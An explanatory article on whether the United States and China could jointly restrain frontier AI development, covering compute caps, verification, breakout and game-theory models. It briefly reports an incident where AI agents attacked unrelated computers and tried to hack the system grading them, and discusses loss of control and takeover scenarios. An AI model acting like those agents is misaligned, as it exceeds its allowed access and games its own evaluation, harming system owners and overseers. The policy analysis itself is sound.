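# Joint US–China restraint as an alternative to AI dominance by either country

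## What is joint restraint, and what is it an alternative to?

Joint restraint means that the United States and China both accept limits on the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The limits could range from a ban on one military use to a halt to the most ambitious research. Joint restraint is an alternative to the lead strategy, the policy of keeping the United States and its democratic allies ahead of China in AI. Both approaches concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Companies in these two countries build nearly all of those models.

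Advocates of an American lead in AI have often described a choice between two futures. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian states would use AI to entrench their power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May 2026, sets out two more detailed scenarios for that year. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead because Washington has tightened its limits on chip sales to China and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. In the second, Washington has done neither, and Chinese models trail by a few months. The first scenario includes cooperation with Beijing, which is presented as easier to get with a large lead, but neither scenario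 has the two governments holding back their own companies under a common rule.

That is the omitted option, and advocates of a lead have tended to call it unverifiable or naive. Some of them have since moved part of the way towards it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, with global coordination as the last of three steps. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

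Much of this concern is about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that nobody gave it and the people responsible can no longer correct it or shut it down. Misuse is a separate danger, in which the system does what a criminal or a hostile state asks. Amodei's main example falls well short of full loss of control. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. No one was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. The incident is evidence for the weaker claim that agents can act far outside their instructions, while his fear also depends on a forecast of how fast capabilities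 will grow.

### From a hotline to a halt

Proposals for the two countries to act together vary widely in strength. This table lists illustrative rules, from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | Example of a rule | What it restricts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident warnings | A government that learns of AI agents attacking foreign computers tells the other government within a day | Nothing |
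| Bans on particular uses | No AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon | Use |
| Shared testing before release | No company releases a frontier model before testing, by a method both countries accept, whether it helps people make biological weapons | Release |
| Slower pace | No company trains a more capable model until outside evaluators have finished examining its last one | Speed of development |
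| Compute cap | No company trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Scale of development |
| Halt | No one develops superintelligence until both governments accept evidence that people could control it | Development beyond a threshold |

Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, which can mislead. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026. Xinhua described it as a dialogue on artificial intelligence in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Nobody has announced talks on whether to build superintelligence in the narrower sense.

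The milder forms of restraint already exist in part. Along with the dialogue, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, though Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods falls short of the rule in the table, since a company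 could learn of a good test and not run it.

The two countries can limit AI development by slowing it, capping compute or halting it. Incident warnings, bans on certain uses and testing manage AI's risks without directly limiting how fast companies develop it. Testing may also slow development, because a company loses revenue if a failed test blocks a release, but the company can still train the model and use it internally.

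People in this dispute often confuse limiting AI development with managing its risks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for regular talks in which technical experts from both governments compare tests and safeguards. They want these talks kept well away from arms control, and they criticise Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for suggesting that the talks might lead to constraints on both countries' AI. They therefore support cooperation but oppose using it to obtain joint limits on development. Anthropic likewise backs safety dialogue with Chinese experts while arguing for a longer lead. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposed "speed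 limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of building its own successors.

It also matters whether one country's restraint depends on the other's. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government would have kept that policy anyway, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A pledge of that sort needs little checking. Under a compute cap, each government would want proof that the other was complying, because a country that stops at the cap gives up something valuable if its rival carries on.

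### Compute, chips and verification

Developers train a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting the billions of internal numbers, called parameters, that determine its output. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For most language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

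training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. For each parameter used, processing a token takes about two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model from 2025, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. Multiplying six operations by 22 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the figure listed by the research group Epoch AI.

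Training on this scale needs a great many specialised chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though it labels the estimate speculative. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision typical of training, and a large run might get 40 percent of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need some 40,000 years. A hundred thousand of them would need just under five months, provided they could exchange results quickly enough to work as one machine. ARI's *The Weakest Link* describes the data centres this requires, which have tens of thousands of connected chips and an enormous, continuous demand for electricity.

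A compute cap is a rule that no developer may train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. Its appeal is that a FLOP count is a physical quantity, whereas "dangerous capability" is a judgement. Epoch AI's estimates illustrate two drawbacks. First, the same cap can restrict one country's companies but not the other's. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would have ruled out Grok 4 but left plenty of room for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which used about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Second, a cap meant to hold capability steady would have to be lowered periodically, because developers learn to do more with less compute. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, used about a fifth of the training compute of the original GPT-4 of March 2023 but scored about 19 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on that index is about 8 points.

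Export controls also restrict compute, but only China's, so they belong to the lead strategy. These US and allied rules limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and they can constrain it because American and allied companies dominate the supply chain. According to Anthropic, Chinese chipmakers lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and cannot make large quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need. As of May 2026, the controls had a sizeable gap because they covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance could reportedly train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Smuggling was another gap, and federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. These details may be out of date, because Washington tightened the chip rules again shortly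 before the November summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Treaty verification is how each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement. Each side typically declares what it has, and the other checks the declaration with satellites, instruments or inspectors. The usual aim is timely detection, which means discovering a violation early enough to respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage. Breaking an agreement to gain such an advantage, openly or secretly, is called breakout. With AI, the time for detection could be short. The Grok 4 training run, which takes five months on 100,000 chips, would take about two months on 250,000, and an inspector who visited twice a year could miss it entirely. Amodei proposes that American companies continuously host outside evaluators with much the same access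 as employees. Whether either government would admit the other's evaluators on those terms is a much harder question.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American AI models are months ahead of Chinese ones. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Brookings put the lag at "several months or more" in a 2026 analysis. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That gap is indirect evidence about China, since Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, but Anthropic reports that these companies have begun keeping their best models private.

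Other measures of the gap are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures are hard to convert into months, since a few points at the top of a test can take a long time to gain. But at the end of November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling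 American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts think greater efficiency also helps explain China's progress.

For joint restraint, the gap between American and Chinese models today may matter less than what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask about the latter in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get out of the United States through smuggling, distillation and espionage. An American slowdown would slow China too if Chinese companies rely heavily on what they get from the United States, but China could catch up if they don't.

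The gap in chips is far wider. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, and the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on more of them in 2026. By comparison, Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion across three years. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter controls, and the ratio leaves out other suppliers on both sides. But the 2026 difference is 25-fold, so the gap would still be large even if the estimate were well off.

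### The questions in dispute

Whether joint restraint is a real alternative to a lead depends on the answers to six questions:

- Would each country do better by keeping an agreement, or by breaking it while the other kept it?
- Could each detect forbidden training in time to respond?
- What would either government do on catching the other, and would the prospect deter cheating?
- Is arms control a fair precedent for a technology that private companies build and sell to everyone?
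- Do the two governments want limits at all, beyond talks and a hotline?
- Should the United States build a longer lead before it seeks an agreement, or would the attempt to build one make agreement harder to reach?

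## Why do advocates of a democratic lead reject a joint slowdown?

In January 2026, eight months before he called for slower frontier AI development, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would convince those countries to stop, because AI is so valuable and there was no real way to enforce a deal.

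That passage contains several claims, and any of them could be true while the others were false. Once the arguments of other advocates are added, the case against joint restraint has five premises:

- The prize is too valuable for either country to give up.
- Nobody could enforce a deal.
- Neither country would see the other cheating in time.
- China would sign and then cheat.
- A deal would bind an open society more tightly than a closed one.

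Detecting cheating in time is mainly a verification problem, as is most of the concern about open and closed societies. Even if each country could watch everything the other did, AI dominance would still be a valuable prize, an agreement would still have no enforcer, and China might still refuse to take part.

### The value of the prize

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He can imagine about $3 trillion a year in revenue for the companies that build it, supply its chips and sell its applications.

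The military value worries him more. A country with powerful AI might defeat even nuclear-armed rivals that lacked it, because its AI might find their submarines or disable the satellites that warn them of a launch. He doesn't claim to know that this is possible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to assume it isn't. He also fears that a small lead could grow, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.

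Anthropic gave a more immediate example in its May paper on 2028. Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released to selected partners, and fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure.

The example supports the claim that being first by a few months can matter a great deal in one field, but it doesn't show that such a lead would bring world domination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military superiority, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little.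 If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of them, it is unclear why anyone should expect the United States to stay in control of it. Anthropic's own description of the competition also weakens the premise. The company rejected the image of a race with a finish line and described an ongoing contest for advantage. In such a contest, a country that cheated for a few months would gain an edge, but its rival could still recover.

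With perfect verification that its rival had stopped, a government would no longer need powerful AI for protection, but it might still want the money, medical advances or power that AI could bring. Amodei calls this the trap, because AI is "such a glittering prize" that people struggle to impose any restraint on it. His evidence comes from US policies that did not require China's consent. Policymakers in Washington, he wrote, had largely rejected even the chip controls and modest regulation that Anthropic wanted.

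Amodei also warned that even if no country could overpower the others, each autocracy could use AI to repress its own people so thoroughly that they could never overthrow it. An agreement between equals might not prevent this. A compute cap would limit how capable the tools of repression became, but it would not stop a government from using the AI it already had.

### The lack of an enforcer

Verification lets a government detect cheating, but enforcement is needed to deter it. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei contrasted countries with companies. One law can bind OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, so each can take precautions knowing that its competitors must do the same. The United States and China have no authority above them to impose such a law. He described their situation as "Hobbesian international anarchy", after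 the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that agreements mean little when nobody has the power to enforce them.

Perfect verification would weaken this premise but not refute it. If Washington learned at once that Beijing had resumed a forbidden training run, it could resume its own, and Beijing would know that in advance. This penalty would not require a world government, but it would require that the honest country be able to catch up.

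Trade restrictions might also be available as a harsher penalty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. That threat might be the mechanism that Amodei could not see. But restricting trade would hurt Americans too, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would keep it up for long.

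### Breakout

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument about time in *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024. He thought it fanciful to hope for a safety treaty because either country could break out of one too easily. Any government that feared superintelligence would also realise that a lead of a few months might be decisive. It would expect its rival to realise this too, so each would be tempted to move first.

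Aschenbrenner thought that limits on AI, at a time when a few months could be decisive, would be as unstable as a world with no nuclear warheads. When the United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts towards the end of the Cold War, each kept thousands of warheads. Neither could have gained much by secretly building more, because the other could still have destroyed it. If both had gone down to zero, a country that secretly built even a small arsenal would have gained a commanding position.

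The argument can be put as a simple condition. An agreement is safe from breakout if

time to detect + time to respond < head start needed for a decisive advantage

Suppose a six-month head start would be decisive. If the United States took two months to discover a secret Chinese training run and three more to get its own programme back to full speed, it would have a month to spare. Instant detection would increase that margin to three months. But if AI were improving so fast that a two-month head start was decisive, even instant detection would not be enough, because the United States would still need three months to get back to full speed.

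Aschenbrenner's argument depends on how quickly AI can improve as well as on what inspectors can see, and it gets stronger as AI does more of the work of building AI. It also depends on the assumption that a lead of months could be decisive, which Bauschard disputes. Aschenbrenner still thought the United States should offer China an agreement once it was clear that the United States would win.

### Whether China would comply

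Amodei doubts that China would fully comply with an AI treaty, but his objection is milder than the common claim that it would sign one and then ignore it. When the interviewer from ChinaTalk mentioned Xi Jinping's decision to take climate change seriously, Amodei answered that China had kept some of its climate commitments and not others, and that he would expect roughly the same with AI. He said treaties might make things 10 percent safer, in which case "we should absolutely seize that 10%". He added that AI companies also vary in how well they live up to their voluntary safety policies.

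In January 2026, Amodei raised a different objection, that authoritarian countries would never agree to stop. Inspectors can catch a government that signs an agreement and cheats, but only inducements or pressure can move one that refuses to sign. His evidence of such reluctance in 2025 was second-hand. He understood that American officials had tried to talk to China about AI safety and had found little interest.

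Anthropic's May paper includes evidence that could support a harsher view. According to the paper, Chinese companies had got round chip controls and copied American models on a large scale. Only three of China's 13 top AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When a US government testing centre used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

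The evidence suggests that Chinese developers are determined to get American technology and that many of them invest little in safety. It is weaker evidence of how Beijing would treat a limit that it had negotiated and that also held back the United States, because none of it involves a broken treaty. China never accepted the chip controls that Washington imposed, and a company with weak safeguards has not necessarily promised strong ones.

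### Open and closed societies

If Congress turned an agreement into law, American companies would have to obey it, and they would find it hard to cheat in secret because their employees talk. In September 2026, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, posted warnings that AI development was accelerating dangerously, and the posts went viral, according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). Someone at a Chinese laboratory who exposed a secret state programme would be taking a much bigger risk. Advocates of a democratic lead therefore worry that the United States would be forced to keep the agreement while China could choose whether to comply.

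Amodei told ChinaTalk that Western companies have to follow a law once it passes, and his January essay describes democracies slowing down by decree while autocracies keep going. Perfect verification would remove most of this problem, because Washington would no longer depend on Chinese whistleblowers to learn of violations. If verification is imperfect, the fact that China is less open is a reason for the United States to demand more intrusive inspection than it would need from a democracy. It would be a reason to reject any deal only if China refused that inspection or the inspection could not work.

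### How Amodei's position changed during 2026

Even in January, Amodei made one exception to his general scepticism about international cooperation on AI. He thought there was some chance of global restraint on biological weapons, because dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either. He also said there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified if clearer evidence of danger appeared.

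By June, Anthropic was discussing the terms of a full pause. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported the company's view that a real pause would require AI companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify.

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace for two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation. The second was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, he explained, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have used them to learn how to control stronger ones. With the newer models they could, and he thought an extra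 year or two of such work would greatly reduce the risk.

In 2025 he had told people who wanted a pause that their most important task was to find compelling evidence of danger, and that only a threat to human civilisation was likely to make two competing superpowers hold back. The incident fell well short of that, but it changed his own view of the pace.

The September essay ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The most feasible was a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, which he had already made an exception for in January. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, would be harder still.

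He argued that a speed limit that slowed progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would take away little of each country's strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left both sides with a deterrent. If the comparison is right, it largely answers Aschenbrenner, whose example of stable arms control was also a cap that left each side well armed. But the comparison has a weakness, because AI that secretly improved itself faster than the limit allowed would keep gaining speed, while a hidden missile adds only one to an arsenal of thousands and does not help to design the next.

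The essay also called for Washington to keep denying China advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry attacked it within two days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

On 30 November Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. About a week later he wrote on social media that Anthropic and the American industry should not stop alone but should join a pause if it was truly global and verifiable and included China (Anadolu Ajansı, *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, "Çin de dahil olursa" yapay zekada duraklamayı destekleyebileceğini belirtti*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO backs global AI pause if China agrees* (2026) describes this as support for a complete pause in development, which goes further than the speed limit.

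The two statements conflict less than they appear to. His first reason in November for opposing a pause was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a pause that verifiably included China would resolve that concern. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would still weigh against a long pause. In December he still called a global pause unlikely and thought it could not last long even if the countries managed to start one.

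Amodei considers a global slowdown with several causes more realistic. Negotiation would play some part, for instance in banning the most horrifying military uses of AI, but each side would mostly slow its own work. The United States would also slow China by blocking chip shipments and theft. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) also lists national regulation and limits on distillation. Amodei thinks these measures together could gain a year or two for safety research. Much of the slowdown would not be joint restraint, because Chinese companies would be slowed by a lack of chips and of access to American models, whatever Beijing had agreed to.

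| Premise | Amodei's position by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The prize is too valuable to give up | Mostly dropped. Going somewhat slower costs little, and he would accept a global pause |
| Nobody could enforce a deal | Softened. A deal is worth attempting, but he doubts that a pause would last |
| Neither country would see cheating in time | Now a condition. Any pause must be verifiable |
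| China would refuse or cheat | Kept as a forecast. He thinks a pause that includes China is unlikely |
| A deal would bind an open society more tightly | Kept in part. The United States must not stop alone |

In January he treated the obstacles as reasons to dismiss a substantial slowdown. By December he treated most of them as reasons to expect a full pause to fail, but he said the United States should join one if it became possible.

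### American reactions

Other advocates of a lead mostly took up the parts of the September plan that did not involve China. Altman called the proposal for outside evaluators inside AI companies a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News. He also welcomed federal safety standards. His tone had changed notably since 2024, when he wrote that there was no third option, but American companies could do all of this without China's cooperation.

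The White House was less receptive, and President Trump argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. Some in the administration already distrusted Anthropic's motives. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, had accused the company of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

Critics of the industry also suspected self-interest. Karpf accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the companies police themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. This does not show that Amodei was insincere, and Karpf granted that his concern might be genuine. But a slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead when it begins. Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to the United States, which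 is why Salib thinks they would reject a deal that locked in the current order.

Shultz objected to combining a slowdown with withholding chips from China. Amodei had told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", and Shultz accused him of agitating for a cold war over AI while denying it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks Amodei did not go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reads the November essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. He thinks that would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.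 If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume research and go as slowly as they could without losing.

Lifland accepts that pessimists about Chinese cooperation may be right, but he would negotiate to find out. His main disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. The United States might be able to spend an extra year or two on this work without losing its lead, especially if export controls lengthened the lead. If the work takes many years, the United States cannot do it safely without China's cooperation, however hard that is to get.

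## Would either country gain by keeping an agreement?

Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout assumes that each country would want to cheat. Whether a country would want to depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, deals with such questions. Most of the dispute over joint restraint is about which of two standard games the countries are playing.

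In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Half a stag is worth more than a rabbit, so each hunter does better to go after the stag if he expects the other to help, and the rabbit if he doesn't.

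If the competition over AI is a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by cheating even when it is sure the other will keep the agreement, so a government that relies on its rival's good faith is naive. If it is a stag hunt, each country prefers to keep the agreement as long as the other does, but they could still end up racing unless each can be convinced that the other will keep it.

### When honesty pays

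Four payoffs decide which game it is:

- **R**: both countries restrain themselves.
- **P**: both race.
- **T**: a country races in secret while its rival keeps the agreement.
- **S**: a country keeps the agreement while its rival races in secret.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains more by racing while its rival holds back than it does if both hold back, whereas in a stag hunt it gains more if both hold back. In both games, a country that expects its rival to race will want to race as well, because holding back alone would leave it worse off than if both raced.

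Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and that both countries then go back to racing. A cheat gets T if nobody notices and P if somebody does. Honesty pays if R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

An honest country also has to worry that its rival will cheat and get away with it. Call the chance of that c. Signing the agreement beats an open race if (1 − c)R + cS ≥ P, or

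c ≤ (R − P) / (R − S)

If inspectors catch the rival cheating, the result is the same race that would have happened without an agreement, so those cases don't affect this comparison. We therefore define c as the chance of undetected cheating among the remaining cases.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the conditions work. They are not estimates.

| Assumption | T | R | P | S | Lowest d at which honesty pays | Highest c at which signing pays |
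| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rivalry | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| A rival's dominance would be terrible | 10 | 6 | 2 | −20 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| An open race also risks loss of control | 10 | 6 | −4 | −20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| So does racing in secret | 4 | 6 | −4 | −20 | 0 | 0.38 |

Under ordinary rivalry, inspectors need an even chance of catching a cheat, and a country should sign unless the chance of undetected cheating is above two in three. If the rival's dominance would be terrible, the country can accept only a 15 percent chance of undetected cheating. If an open race is dangerous too, it can accept 38 percent, because the alternative to signing is much worse. In the last row, the danger also makes T lower than R, so a country whose rival complies does better by complying too, even if its cheating would never be discovered. The game is then a stag hunt.

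The table keeps S at −20 throughout, which makes signing look slightly better than it should. A rival that raced in secret might also lose control, which would lower S. If S fell to −26, the highest acceptable c in the last two rows would be 0.31.

Better detection also helps the honest country directly. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that China cheats. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, c is 0.33, which is low enough to justify signing in the third row but not in the second. If they catch 90 percent, c falls to 0.09, which is low enough in every row.

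### What the two camps disagree about

The condition for d does not include S, and the condition for c does not include T. The harm the United States would suffer under Chinese dominance is therefore a reason to be careful about signing an agreement, but not a reason to cheat while China is complying.

Advocates of a lead tend to put S very low and T high. They treat P as tolerable, since they expect the United States to win a race and people to stay in control of the result. Critics put P much lower, and T lower too, because they think a race could end with nobody in control. They need not think that Chinese dominance would be bearable. It is as bad in the last two rows of the table as in the second, yet there is more room for an agreement in those two rows.

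Hunter Ash, a commentator who rejects most worries about AI safety, gives the bluntest version of the argument from S. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes his claim that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but Ash thinks building superintelligence and using it are the same act, so the victim of a secret project would have no chance to retaliate. He concludes that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

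The essay's reply is that this figure depends on how bad doom is. If restraint by both sides is worth zero, cheating on an honest rival stops paying once

chance of losing control > 1 / (1 + how many times worse doom is than winning is good)

The threshold is 50 percent only if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if doom is 99 times as bad, it falls to 1 percent. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more.

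That answers Ash's point about temptation, but not the worry about a victim who cannot retaliate, which concerns c. Even in a stag hunt, a government that thinks its rival may be foolish enough to race in secret has good reason to race too.

### How much danger would be enough

Several recent models apply this reasoning to the United States and China. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, considered two countries trying to build AI that could replace people at most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both bear the cost of the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

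extra chance of coming first × (value of first place − value of second place) > shared cost

Suppose a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent. It then no longer benefits from cheating once the shared harm is more than a quarter of the difference in value between first and second place. This threshold is much lower than the whole value of coming first, because a country that holds back may still come first, and it gets some benefit from coming second.

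Abraham and colleagues also considered a case in which the countries choose repeatedly until one succeeds. If the advantage of coming first outweighs the danger, each can still deter the other by threatening to accelerate permanently after any violation. The threat weakens as success gets closer, because there is less future cooperation to lose. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) added risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and concluded that they could make cooperation possible.

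*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed model of a halt. In the model, a state that races moves faster but runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses avoids this risk. Even if both pause, one of them eventually reaches superintelligence, so pausing is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban.

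Their formulas show how much each country must fear losing control for a joint pause to be stable. In their case of bitter rivals, the loser gets nothing and both countries have a fairly clear idea of what success would take. If the two are equally capable, a joint pause is stable once each thinks losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. Between those figures the game is a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

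The two countries' incentives differ when one is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73 percent of the time if both took the same precautions. It will pause if its rival does too, as long as it thinks losing control is at least 0.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The country behind will match a pause only if that ratio is at least 2.8, because racing is its best chance to overtake. If both countries put the ratio between 0.4 and 2.8, both race, because the laggard won't pause and the leader will pause against a racing rival only if the ratio is above about 4.3. A leader with a bigger lead may hold back alone. If it would win 90 percent of the time, it pauses while the laggard races at any ratio between about 1 and 3.7.

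Roussel and colleagues think there is limited but growing room for a joint pause. They cite warnings from researchers, polls of Americans, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, and the government safety institutes that followed it. In the declaration, 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from frontier AI. This is decent evidence that concern has spread, but it doesn't show how either president would weigh losing control of AI against losing to the other country.

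### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) tried to show that advocates of a race for superintelligence refute their own case. For the sake of argument, they assumed, as the advocates do, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

If both are true, a country that sees its rival about to succeed has a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres while it still can. A system that could defeat a nuclear power would also be disastrous if it escaped control. It could give a decisive advantage only by improving very fast, and it would be hardest to control during that time. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end American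 democracy. War lowers P, and the other two dangers lower both P and T. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) adds that there is reason to fear war even if the advantage isn't real. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. The belief that the two countries are in a race could also help start one.

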